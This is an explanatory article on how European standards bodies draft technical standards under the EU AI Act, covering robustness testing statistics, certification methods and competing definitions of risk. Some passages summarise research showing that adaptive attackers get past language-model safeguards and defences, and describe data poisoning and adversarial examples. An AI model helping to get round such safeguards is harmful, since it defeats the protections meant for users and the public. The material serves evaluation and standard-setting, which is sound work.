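# Writing harmonised AI standards at the research frontier: how safety and security requirements interact

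## Who writes the standards for the EU AI Act and what they are for

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, is the European Union's general law on AI. Its most demanding rules apply to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes software for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The Act sets out what these systems must achieve and relies on harmonised standards for the technical detail. These are European standards that the European Commission, the EU's executive, requests from standards bodies and then cites in the EU's Official Journal in support of a law. Most of the drafting happens in JTC 21, a joint committee on AI run by two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC.

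Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair, puts "standardising at the frontier of research" and "complex interplays between standards" at the top of the list of challenges in his conference slides, *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations* (2025). His example of these interplays is the safety and security "worlds".

A standard usually describes something engineers already know how to do. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023), in an online guide to standard setting under the Act, give the example of lead in food. Experts set a limit in parts per million, a laboratory tests a sample, and someone who knows no toxicology can tell from the result whether the food passes. Pouget and colleagues doubt that the experts writing the AI standards will set limits like this, because the products are too varied and nobody has decades of experience with them. They expect standards that describe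 a process and leave much to expert judgement.

Safety means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people, whatever the cause, and standards for the AI Act also cover harm to fundamental rights. Security means protection of a system and its data against deliberate interference or unauthorised access. The aims overlap, since an attacker can cause an accident. But safety engineers tend to start from hazards and security engineers from adversaries, so they can disagree about the same measure. For example, a detailed log can help safety engineers reconstruct an accident, while security engineers may see it as more data that an attacker could steal.

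### What the law leaves to the standards

The AI Act follows the pattern of other EU product laws. According to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, the law defines essential requirements and technical standards define concrete ways to meet them. When a technique improves, experts can revise the standard without legislators having to reopen the law.

The legal test for compliance also changes over time. In the European Commission's text of Article 8, compliance depends on the system's intended purpose and on the "generally acknowledged state of the art", meaning the current level of technical knowledge and practice. The state of the art is much easier to establish in settled engineering fields than in areas where researchers still disagree about whether a defence works.

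The Act requires, for example, that the risk left over after all precautions be acceptable, but leaves open to whom. According to Pouget and colleagues, a standard could require a team that knows the application, the technology and what society expects of both. It could also set out when to consult stakeholders and how to estimate the remaining risk, or supply a checklist of hazards that any competent practitioner should know. These choices help decide how much risk the public bears, so the committee is a tempting place to reopen old arguments. Hallensleben's list of problems includes "attempts to re-negotiate the AI Act through standards".

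Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider, the company or body that develops a system and puts it on the market, may instead interpret the law itself and argue its own case. The advantage of following a cited standard is the presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Authorities can still find a breach, but they have to prove it, which the European Commission describes as a shift in the burden of proof.

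The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover" the requirements, according to the wording the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*. A standard that omits a subject therefore creates no presumption on that subject. Certain product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. Under the Act as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if the AI standards cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Common specifications, which the Commission may adopt as a substitute for standards, can fill any gaps.

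### One standard from request to citation

EN 18286, on quality management, is the first AI Act standard to complete the whole process, so it is the example used here. It began with a standardisation request, the Commission's formal order for standards on listed subjects by a set date. The Commission issued its request on AI in May 2023, more than a year before the Act's final text appeared, and revised it in June 2025. The ten subjects are risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The request lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity separately, although a single article of the Act covers all three.

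An international standard for quality management, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed. The Commission thought the standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so it asked for a new one.

Experts in a working group of JTC 21 write the draft. CEN and CENELEC do not pay them, and confidentiality rules stop them from disclosing the text or the discussions. The draft moves on once the experts agree unanimously or, failing that, reach consensus.

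The Commission checks whether a draft is fit for citation through the harmonised standards (HAS) assessment. For some other laws it hires consultants, but Pouget and colleagues report that it decided to assess the AI Act standards itself, with preliminary assessments of the drafts and a final one after publication. Commission officials also attend meetings as "European Counsellors", though they do not draft. Hallensleben presents the direct assessment as a remedy for disputes over what the Act means and what makes a standard citable. It should at least spare the drafters some late surprises. It also means that the Commission requests the standard, advises on it during drafting and then judges the result.

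A complete draft, now with the prefix prEN, goes to enquiry, which consists of public comment and a first national vote. The national standards bodies collect the comments, which often contradict one another. The working group can look for a compromise, reject a comment and risk that country voting against the draft later, or drop the disputed material. Dropping material matters for standards at the research frontier because experts are likely to deadlock on unsettled questions, and every omission narrows what the finished standard covers. The quality management draft was the first to enter enquiry, on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of a Commission page. Most of the other enquiries start between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Hallensleben's slides.

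In the formal vote, the national bodies accept or reject the revised text and should propose only minor edits. The vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the adoption to 12 July. At the end of July, CEN-CENELEC announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard had been published and called it the first harmonised standard for the Act. Strictly speaking, that description was premature, because the Commission had not yet cited the standard.

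A standard meant for citation includes an annex, by convention Annex ZA, with a table that links the standard's clauses to provisions of the law. If the table links no clause to a particular legal duty, following the standard gives a provider no presumption of conformity with that duty.

Citing a standard requires a Commission decision. Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 cited EN 18286 with effect from 14 October 2026, and the Commission announced the citation on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

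The legal protection that EN 18286, the first standard cited, gives on Article 17 is less certain than the announcements suggest. The standard mainly supports that article, which covers quality management and is in Section 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. But the clause that creates the presumption of conformity for high-risk systems mentions only Section 2, and the recitals of the European Commission's standardisation request likewise refer to Articles 9 to 15. The 2026 amendment left that clause unchanged but added a paragraph on future standards that refers to a presumption for Sections 2 and 3 together, so legislators seem to have assumed that the presumption already covered both.

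### The duties that the standards must cover

Articles 9 and 12 to 15 matter most here. Regulation 2026/1744 changed much of the Act in July 2026 but did not reword any of them.

In the European Commission's text, Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs for the whole life of the AI system. The provider identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimates those that may arise in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. It then takes measures against the identified risks and revisits the analysis as data comes in from systems already in use. The duty covers only risks that better design or better information can reasonably reduce.

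The remaining risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The article does not specify who decides this, or at what level. Providers must also test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand, but the Act supplies no figures. Article 9 therefore presupposes that somebody can choose a sensible threshold, which is the first of the chair's difficulties.

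Article 9(4) addresses the second difficulty. When choosing measures against risk, the provider must give due consideration to the "effects and possible interaction" of all the requirements for high-risk systems combined. The stated aim is to reduce risk more effectively while striking "an appropriate balance" between the measures. So a provider cannot properly fulfil the logging and cybersecurity duties in separate departments that never consult each other. If a safety measure weakens security, the provider must weigh the two, but Article 9(4) sets no order of priority between them.

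Three of the requirements give people information about the system or control over it:

- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify risky situations and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use.
- Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers, the organisations that use the system, to understand its output and use it appropriately. Clear instructions must come with the system.
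- Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. They must be able to notice anomalies, disregard or reverse an output, and interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

All of this serves safety, but for security it also creates records to protect and controls that the wrong person might gain access to.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its second paragraph instructs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, which suggests that the existing ones are inadequate.

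Two later paragraphs of the article separate problems by cause. Article 15(4) covers robustness, a system's ability to keep performing under errors, faults and unusual or changed inputs. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to these problems, whether they arise inside the system or in its surroundings. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. For systems that keep learning after sale, providers must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the inputs for later decisions.

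Article 15(5) requires systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It lists poisoning, which is tampering with training data or pre-trained components so that the resulting model misbehaves. It also lists adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality.

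On paper, the cause of a failure determines whether it falls under Article 15(4) or 15(5). If a camera system misreads a road sign because mud covers it, the failure belongs under 15(4). If the system misreads the sign because someone has stuck a carefully designed patch on it, the failure belongs under 15(5), although the model may be going wrong in much the same way. Article 15(4) also requires resilience to faults to be as great as possible, whereas 15(5) requires security measures to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

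The 2026 amendment added Article 42(3), which concerns AI systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. If such a system meets that law's conditions, authorities must treat it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but not the robustness requirements. A provider may therefore demonstrate security under one law and robustness under another, which could make the weighing in Article 9(4) harder.

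The Commission must also specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will limit particular duties, including those in Articles 9 to 15, for products whose own legislation protects people at least as well. The Act's main regime no longer covers machinery. The Commission will instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and until machinery has its own AI standards, the AI Act standards will also give a presumption of conformity under that regulation.

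### Who sits on JTC 21

JTC 21 first met in June 2021, and the Danish standards body runs its secretariat. Hallensleben counts about 200 experts from some 25 countries working in it directly and more than 1,000 others involved at national level. The slides call this a record size and attribute it to the breadth of interests and applications and AI's high profile.

The committee has five working groups:

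| Working group | Field |
|---|---|
| WG 1 | Strategic advice |
| WG 2 | Operational aspects |
| WG 3 | Engineering aspects |
| WG 4 | Foundational and societal aspects |
| WG 5 | Cybersecurity |

WG 5 is the only working group for which the slides name partners. It works with ETSI, the third of the European standards bodies, with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and with JTC 13, the CEN-CENELEC committee on cybersecurity. This brings in people who know cybersecurity, but it also builds the division between the two fields into the committee's structure. A separate coherence group is responsible for keeping the texts consistent.

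Experts usually join through their national standards bodies, which typically charge a fee for committee membership. A code of conduct requires them to work for the benefit of Europe as a whole, even against the preferences of whoever pays their salary and travel. The national bodies hold the votes. Organisations that represent small firms, consumers, trade unions or environmental interests can comment without joining a national committee, and some receive EU funding to do so. CEN-CENELEC also cites a task group on inclusiveness, which publishes a newsletter with help from the European Trade Union Confederation.

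Hallensleben describes the documents as the visible product of this work. The other product is the agreement of "all relevant stakeholders", which gives the documents their legitimacy. The first divide this agreement has to bridge is between the safety and security communities, so the slides present the second difficulty as a matter of people as well as texts. They give no example of a disputed clause, which makes them good evidence that the chair sees a problem but weak evidence of how large it is.

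Critics question the legitimacy of the standard-setting process. Pouget and colleagues report complaints that it happens behind closed doors and that well-resourced technology companies dominate it. The second complaint is plausible, since participants are unpaid by default. However, some respondents to a Commission consultation thought the system worked well. The European Ombudsman has since backed the complaint about secrecy, calling on the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the development of the standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A complainant had raised both the transparency rules and the mix of experts in JTC 21 with the Commission in January 2025, according to an Ombudsman case document.

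Working drafts are confidential and the finished standards are usually for sale, so much of the public discussion relies on extracts, contents lists and what officials choose to disclose. This makes it harder to judge how the drafts weigh safety against security.

### The position at the end of 2026

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. After JTC 21 missed its deadlines, legislators postponed these dates, and the amending regulation lists the delay in standards as one of the reasons. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the legislation in Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public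 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

General-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and go into many systems, come under separate rules. The Commission has endorsed a code of practice for them, but following it gives no presumption of conformity. The Commission had not requested any standards for these models by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service last updated on 21 October 2026.

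The same timeline lists EN 18286 as the only harmonised standard under the Act, with the rest still in development. It covers quality management, including how a provider organises its governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. It may have come first because a committee can agree on much of this without deciding how to measure robustness or how secure a model has to be. Providers of Annex III systems had a little over thirteen months left at that point, and no cited standard was devoted to any of Articles 9 to 15.

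## Turning unsettled research into requirements that can be tested

To turn a measurement of accuracy or robustness into a requirement, somebody has to decide what to measure, under which conditions, and how good the result must be. Research has settled only some of these questions, so these may not be the easiest of the missing standards to write, even though engineers measure both properties all the time.

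### The parts of a testable requirement

A requirement that a laboratory can test has five parts: a property, a metric, a test method, a threshold and a stated range of conditions. The limit on lead in food has all five. An equivalent requirement could be written for AI software that marks suspected tumours on CT scans. Hospitals try to keep radiation doses low, but a lower dose gives a noisier image. A robustness requirement could be that when the dose falls by up to 30%, the share of tumours the software finds drops by no more than two percentage points (both figures are invented).

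| Part | In the example | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Detection stays stable when the dose falls | Researchers can list candidates, but the intended use determines which ones matter |
| Metric | Share of real tumours found | Researchers offer many, and the choice depends on which errors do most harm |
| Test method | Pairs of scans that differ only in dose | Researchers, for changes they know how to reproduce |
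| Threshold | A drop of two percentage points at most | Whoever judges how much harm is acceptable |
| Conditions | Doses down to 70% of normal, on named scanner models | Whoever has data on how hospitals use the software |

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) separates "robustness of what" from "robustness to what". The "of what" is the aspect of performance that must stay stable, and it varies with the job. A filter that picks videos for children should almost never let a harmful one through, even if it blocks many harmless ones. A shop may accept false alarms from a system that spots shoplifters, as long as the system misses few thieves. These systems need different metrics, and no experiment can show that one metric is right in general. The "to what" also varies. Deliberate manipulation is a serious concern for a self-driving car but may hardly matter to an epidemiologist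 using a model to forecast the spread of a virus.

Accuracy is simpler than robustness because it concerns normal use, which a provider can sample. Robustness also covers an open-ended list of departures from normal use, so somebody has to decide which ones to include.

Research helps least with setting the threshold. A study can show that detection fell by two points and how certain that estimate is. Whether two points is acceptable depends on how many of the missed tumours a radiologist would catch anyway, and on what happens to the patients whose tumours nobody catches. The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, deals with acceptability in general, but someone still has to turn "acceptable" into a number for each system.

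### What a run of clean tests supports

The simplest test is to run the system many times and count the failures. Even if there are none, the true failure rate may be above zero, since a system that fails once in a thousand attempts will often complete a few hundred without failing.

If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so this rate is close to 3/n. A provider whose system passes all 3,000 tests can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than 0.1% of the time.

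A standard could adopt this arithmetic without waiting for further research. The arithmetic also shows how much testing an ambitious claim requires. Supporting a claimed failure rate below one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. A single failure among 3,000 tests raises the bound to about 0.16%, and the provider would need around 4,700 tests in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 0.1%.

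The bound holds only if the tests are independent and the data are fresh. If the 3,000 images come from 30 video recordings, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests, which would raise the bound to about 10% (3/30). A developer who repairs the failures and reruns the same tests has fitted the system to those tests, so passing them is much weaker evidence than if the system had passed the first time.

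Even a perfectly run test supports a claim only about inputs like those tested. Suppose 1% of a hospital's scans come from a scanner model that is missing from the test set, and the software fails on all of them. The provider has run 3,000 tests without a failure and calculated an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, but the real rate is at least 1%. More tests of the same kind would lower the bound and make the provider more confident in a false claim. Only someone who knows hospitals well enough to notice the missing scanner can correct the mistake.

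A low average failure rate does not limit how often an attack succeeds, because attackers choose their inputs. An attacker who finds the one image in a thousand that fools the system can use it repeatedly.

### What a robustness certificate guarantees

Researchers can sometimes prove that no input change below a certain size will alter a model's answer, which gives more assurance than sampling. Randomised smoothing is a well-known way to obtain such a proof for large neural networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the version described here in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

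The provider takes an image, makes many copies and adds random noise to each. The noise follows a bell curve, with a spread that engineers call σ. The model classifies all the copies, and the system returns the most common answer. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning answer and pB the probability that it receives the runner-up. The system's answer then stays the same for every change to the image smaller than the radius

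R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A probability of 0.99 becomes about 2.33, and 0.01 becomes about −2.33.

The formula follows from how far an attacker must move the cloud of noisy copies to change the answer. Changing the input by a distance r shifts the cloud by r, but the shifted cloud still overlaps the old one. In the worst case, the winner's position on the bell curve falls by r/σ and the runner-up's rises by r/σ. The answer can flip only once the two positions meet, which happens at r = R. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

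Nobody knows pA exactly, so the provider estimates it, again using the 3/n rule. If 300 noisy copies all receive the same answer, the chance of any other answer is below 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. That is enough for pA = 0.99 and the radius of 1.16. The proof therefore holds with 95% confidence, and the provider can easily raise that level by making more copies.

This is attractive to a drafter because the property, metric, method and conditions are all exact, and two laboratories would get nearly the same result. The first problem is what 1.16 means in practice.

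The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value in the image, on a scale where 0 is dark and 1 is full brightness. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. An attacker who changes all of them equally can shift each by about 0.003, less than one of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, before the guarantee stops applying. A sticker 20 pixels square that changes each value under it by half the scale makes a change of length 17. The patch on a road sign is therefore likely to fall far outside the guarantee, as are many ordinary events, such as fog or a tilted camera.

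A certificate also applies to only one image at a time. A provider can report the share of a test set that received certificates. Cohen and colleagues, for example, reported that their system was both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images in a standard collection of photographs. But the test set is still a sample, so all the limits described in the previous section apply. A certificate also concerns only stability, so a model that reliably classifies a tumour as healthy tissue can receive one with a large radius. It does not cover poisoned training data or stolen models. Adding more noise can enlarge the radius but somewhat reduces accuracy.

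No published method converts a radius into a level of harm. If drafters wrote "at least 1.16" into a standard, the requirement would be precise and repeatable, but its connection to anyone's safety would be unclear.

### Tests against attackers who adapt

Testers have to check whatever no certificate covers by trying to make the system fail. One successful attempt proves that the system is vulnerable, but even a thousand failed attempts can't rule out a weakness, because a different attacker may try something else.

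Defences have often proved much weaker against attackers who adapt to them than first reported. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine newly published defences for image classifiers and defeated six completely and a seventh in part. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with language models. It tested twelve defences meant to prevent the misuse or hijacking of such models. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

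A fixed test overstates security for the same reason that a reused test set overstates reliability. The designers of a defence know the standard attacks and work until those attacks fail. Real attackers then study the defence and look for something the designers did not try. If a standard listed particular attacks, providers could tune their defences to those attacks and would still be certified after attackers had switched to new ones.

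Drafters could specify the attacker instead of the attack, by fixing how much the testers know about the system, what access they have and how long they may work. Such a test is closer to the real threat but harder to reproduce, because two competent teams working under the same limits may get different results.

The effort needed to get past a model's safeguards might serve as a metric. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its testers had found ways past the safeguards of every system they examined. But the expert time they needed rose roughly fortyfold between two models released six months apart. A pass-or-fail test would have missed this improvement because both models would have failed. A threshold in expert hours would still need regular revision, since better tools let attackers do more in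 each hour. The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, has its own acceptance criteria for security measures.

### What the ISO/IEC 24029 series offers

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on the robustness of neural networks for years, and JTC 21 can build on their documents. Part 1 of their series, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is a technical report that surveys methods. In late 2025 it was the only international document on robustness that the EU had adopted, according to Tamponi and colleagues, who call it "highly generic". Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about a network's behaviour.

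Part 3 covers statistical methods. ISO/IEC (2025) released the full draft for comment in December 2025, and the ballot ran until 27 April 2026. Because the draft was public, it gives an unusually clear view of how standards writers handle robustness.

The draft requires an organisation to define the system's domain of use, meaning the range of inputs it is meant to handle. The organisation then states whether it is testing robustness inside that domain or beyond it. For a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany, background noise is an in-domain problem and Austrian German is an out-of-domain one. The draft describes four properties that a tester might examine:

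- Stability means that the output does not change when the input changes in a specified way.
- Sensitivity concerns how far the output, or the model's confidence in it, moves when the input varies.
- Relevance concerns which parts of the input influenced the output, and whether a person finds that influence acceptable.
- Reachability concerns whether a system that acts repeatedly can end up in a specified set of states, such as dangerous ones.

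The draft describes several kinds of test. One measures how much performance drops between normal and abnormal data. Another applies a particular disturbance, such as random typing errors, and counts how often the output changes. A third uses simulation to estimate the probability of rare failures. The draft states that statistical methods explore a wide range of inputs and can produce counterexamples but, unlike some formal methods, give no guarantee. For two of the more theoretical techniques, it recommends using the results only to compare models, never to judge one in absolute terms.

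The draft also requires providers to test meaningful combinations of disturbances as well as single ones. Once the system is in use, the provider must collect representative data at intervals that suit the risk and check it against the original thresholds. The draft recommends a new check when engineers move a network to different hardware, since a change in numerical precision can change the network's behaviour.

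The organisation must choose a figure for the threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the context and existing good practice. ISO and IEC supply no figures. An earlier, looser clause allows a provider that sets no threshold at the outset to define one during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". A provider could therefore see roughly how well the system performs before setting the threshold.

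A more basic weakness of the draft's pass rule is that it sets no minimum number of tests and no confidence level. A system counts as robust in a given respect if its measured failure rate is below the threshold, so a provider with a threshold of 0.1% could run 100 tests, observe no failures and pass. By the 3/n rule, this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, thirty times the threshold. Comparing the threshold with this upper bound instead of the measured rate would close the gap, and the statistical methods for doing so are old and uncontroversial.

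The draft covers attacks only in two sentences at the end, which describe measuring how often a network errs when known techniques alter its inputs by up to a fixed maximum. Fixed tests of this kind have repeatedly made weak defences look stronger than they were. The whole series applies only to neural networks, while the AI Act covers other kinds of AI system too. Tamponi and colleagues also doubt that one additional part can supply enough detail for all the contexts in which providers will use it.

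### Requirements without a number

When drafters cannot agree on a figure, they can usually write a binding requirement for a process instead. A public sample of the May 2026 draft on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (Part 1), shows how. The provider decides what level of traceability suits the system's purpose, using a table of questions about the hazards it has identified. For example, if a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep logs until it is possible to identify and attribute that harm. The table sets no retention period in days, but an assessor can still check whether the provider answered the question and acted on the answer.

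This works well for logs because the reason for keeping them largely determines how long to keep them. A similar table for robustness would be harder to write. Asking whether the harm is irreversible may show that a system needs a strict threshold, but it does not determine what that threshold should be.

The other solutions, which often appear alongside a process, are to let the provider set the threshold, require a written justification, or refer to good practice and the state of the art. ISO and IEC use all of these in Part 3. Written justification is the most useful because an authority can examine it, but a provider can argue well for a badly chosen threshold. Referring to the state of the art keeps a standard from becoming outdated, but leaves the provider to work out what the state of the art requires.

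In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman which checklist it would use for the final assessment of the AI standards. Under the checklist, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company behind it. About a dozen officials had already applied these criteria to all the drafts in February 2025, and the level of detail in the technical requirements was among the main problems they found.

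A strict reading of the checklist would rule out much of what drafters can write about robustness. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), had already accepted that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds, or ways to measure robustness, for every high-risk system. The brief, which does not necessarily state the Commission's official position, says standards should instead set criteria for choosing metrics and thresholds, so that a provider has to demonstrate that its choices are appropriate and effective.

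The two positions are compatible if a standard separates choosing a threshold from meeting it. The provider chooses the threshold by a prescribed method and declares it, together with the conditions. The product must then meet the declared threshold in a test that anyone can repeat. This second step is a product requirement. Similarly, some clauses in the logging draft cover what the system must be able to do, and others cover what the provider must decide. The Commission had said it would assess every requested draft before enquiry, so it presumably found this mixture acceptable, at least at that stage.

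The first step is the weak point because a provider has an interest in choosing a threshold that its product already meets. If the criteria for choosing are loose, an authority that wants to rebut the presumption of conformity would have to show that a figure was too lenient even though the standard let the provider choose it. Fixed numbers would prevent this, spare small companies a great deal of argument, and let buyers compare products.

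Tamponi and colleagues object that a fixed number cannot suit every context, and that static standards go out of date. The first objection is strong, since a tolerable error rate for a tumour detector has no bearing on software that ranks job applicants. The second seems to hold for some numbers more than others. A limit based on what current systems can achieve, or on which attacks are currently known, may be obsolete before the standard is published. A limit based on how much harm people will accept should last much longer, because better technology makes it easier to meet without making it wrong. Even then, if every product could meet the limit easily, systems well below the state of the art would receive the presumption of conformity.

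A standard for all sectors could set the requirements that will stay valid because they do not depend on unsettled research. It could require a confidence level, fresh and independent test data, a threshold declared before testing, and a comparison of that threshold with the upper confidence bound. It could also require security testers to adapt their methods to the system they are testing. These requirements would remove a good deal of arbitrary choice. The numbers for particular uses would then belong in more specialised documents.

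Tamponi and colleagues propose such a structure. General standards would set the principles and terms, and sector standards would identify the relevant risks and match them to tests. Providers could keep adding to a repository of methods, benchmarks and lessons learned. The repository is the most appealing part of the proposal, but its legal status is the least settled. Only a cited text gives a presumption of conformity, so a repository that changes every month would need some other legal basis.

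For accuracy, JTC 21 and its international counterpart are already writing specialised standards on how to evaluate computer vision and language processing systems. According to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), in its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), these cover how to select, carry out and interpret evaluations. They should help with metrics and methods, but the published descriptions mention no thresholds.

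### The splitting of prEN 18229

JTC 21 at first planned to cover five subjects of the standardisation request in one "AI trustworthiness framework": logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, an undated appeal on a website for standards experts, shows that the drafters lacked authors for accuracy and robustness and were "urgently looking for experts" in both.

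By May 2025 the framework, now numbered prEN 18229, had separate parts, and Part 2 covered both accuracy and robustness. In November 2025 Commission officials told the committee that much of the general delay was due to a shortage of technical expertise. Part 2 was nevertheless due to enter enquiry on 11 February 2026, according to the calendar presented at that meeting.

For a while this looked achievable. The working group dealt with the last requests for changes on 28 and 30 January, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The group was due to send the final version to the Commission in February for the check that precedes an enquiry.

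The draft then disappeared from the public lists. The document that entered enquiry on 28 May 2026 as Part 1 covered only logging. In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight, but none on accuracy or robustness. The two subjects returned on 4 August 2026, when the German standards body DIN recorded the start of two new projects, Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness.

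The old number has caused some confusion. prEN 18229-2 is now about transparency, but in November 2026 DIN's entry for it still had the title "Accuracy and robustness", above a summary that describes transparency. A robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, particularly emphasises prEN 18229-2 under the old title. A provider who follows that advice and orders the current Part 2 may receive a draft about transparency instead.

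The project entries do not explain the split. The timing suggests that the accuracy and robustness text did not pass the Commission's check, or that the committee withdrew it for reworking. Given the checklist, neither would be surprising, because these are the subjects in which product requirements most need numbers and research is least able to supply them. The committee may also have wanted one part for each subject, since the Commission's request lists the five subjects separately and its 2025 review criticised the structure and scope of the drafts. That would not explain why three subjects went forward while two began again as new projects.

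StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives the scope of Part 4 as "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" for accuracy in any sector. The scope of the logging draft has the same wording apart from the subject, so there is little indication of how the drafters will handle thresholds. DIN's entries for Parts 4 and 5 show no draft open for comment. CEN expects to publish the logging part at the end of May 2027, about a year after the start of its enquiry. At that pace, the parts on accuracy and robustness would have to enter enquiry in December 2026 to be published when the first high-risk rules apply on 2 December 2027, and the Commission would still have to cite them.

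## How safety standards and security standards define risk

A threshold for accuracy or robustness depends on how much risk is acceptable, so the AI Act standards need an agreed definition of "risk". Standards bodies already use at least three definitions, and engineers who start from different ones can find different problems in the same system.

Software that reads the sensors in a waterworks and closes a valve when the water looks contaminated would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the water supply.

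### Three definitions of risk

ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety requirements into standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. A safety engineer at the waterworks would estimate how often contaminated water gets past the valve and how ill customers become. The AI Act defines risk the same way, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) repeats the definition for the risk management standard.

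ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management in organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The objectives are the organisation's own, and the effect can be good or bad. A manager at the company that makes the valve software might list a lawsuit, a late delivery and the chance of winning a second contract as risks. Illness among customers also counts as a risk if the company has made public health one of its objectives, or if the illness would cost the company money.

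Security engineers look for threats that could exploit vulnerabilities in assets. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines an asset as anything of value, such as training data, the functions the system performs or the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). It defines an adversary as someone who wants to steal, alter or disable the asset, and a vulnerability as a weakness that lets them do it. At the waterworks, a stolen copy of the model is a loss even if the valve keeps working.

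ISO/IEC 27000, which defines the vocabulary for the best-known family of information security standards, describes the harm from a security risk as harm to an organisation. A thorough security analysis of a water supply can therefore leave out the people who drink the water, unless someone deliberately includes them.

| | Product safety | Management systems | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of risk | Probability and severity of harm | Effect of uncertainty on objectives | Threats that exploit vulnerabilities in assets |
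| What it protects | People, property and the environment | The organisation's objectives | The system, its data and their owner |
| Example at the waterworks | Customers drink contaminated water | The software company loses its contract | An intruder sends false readings or copies the model |

A system can do well under one definition and badly under another. Lin and colleagues give the examples of a self-driving car that drives safely until someone hacks it, and a medical system that keeps its data secure but gives biased results.

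### Why the Commission turned down ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its work on AI. Consultants and testing firms around the world soon offered services for it, and adopting it would have saved JTC 21 much drafting. *The Role of European Standardization for AI* (Hallensleben, 2025) describes the EU's response to adopting it as a "clear and early" no and attributes that decision to several mismatches.

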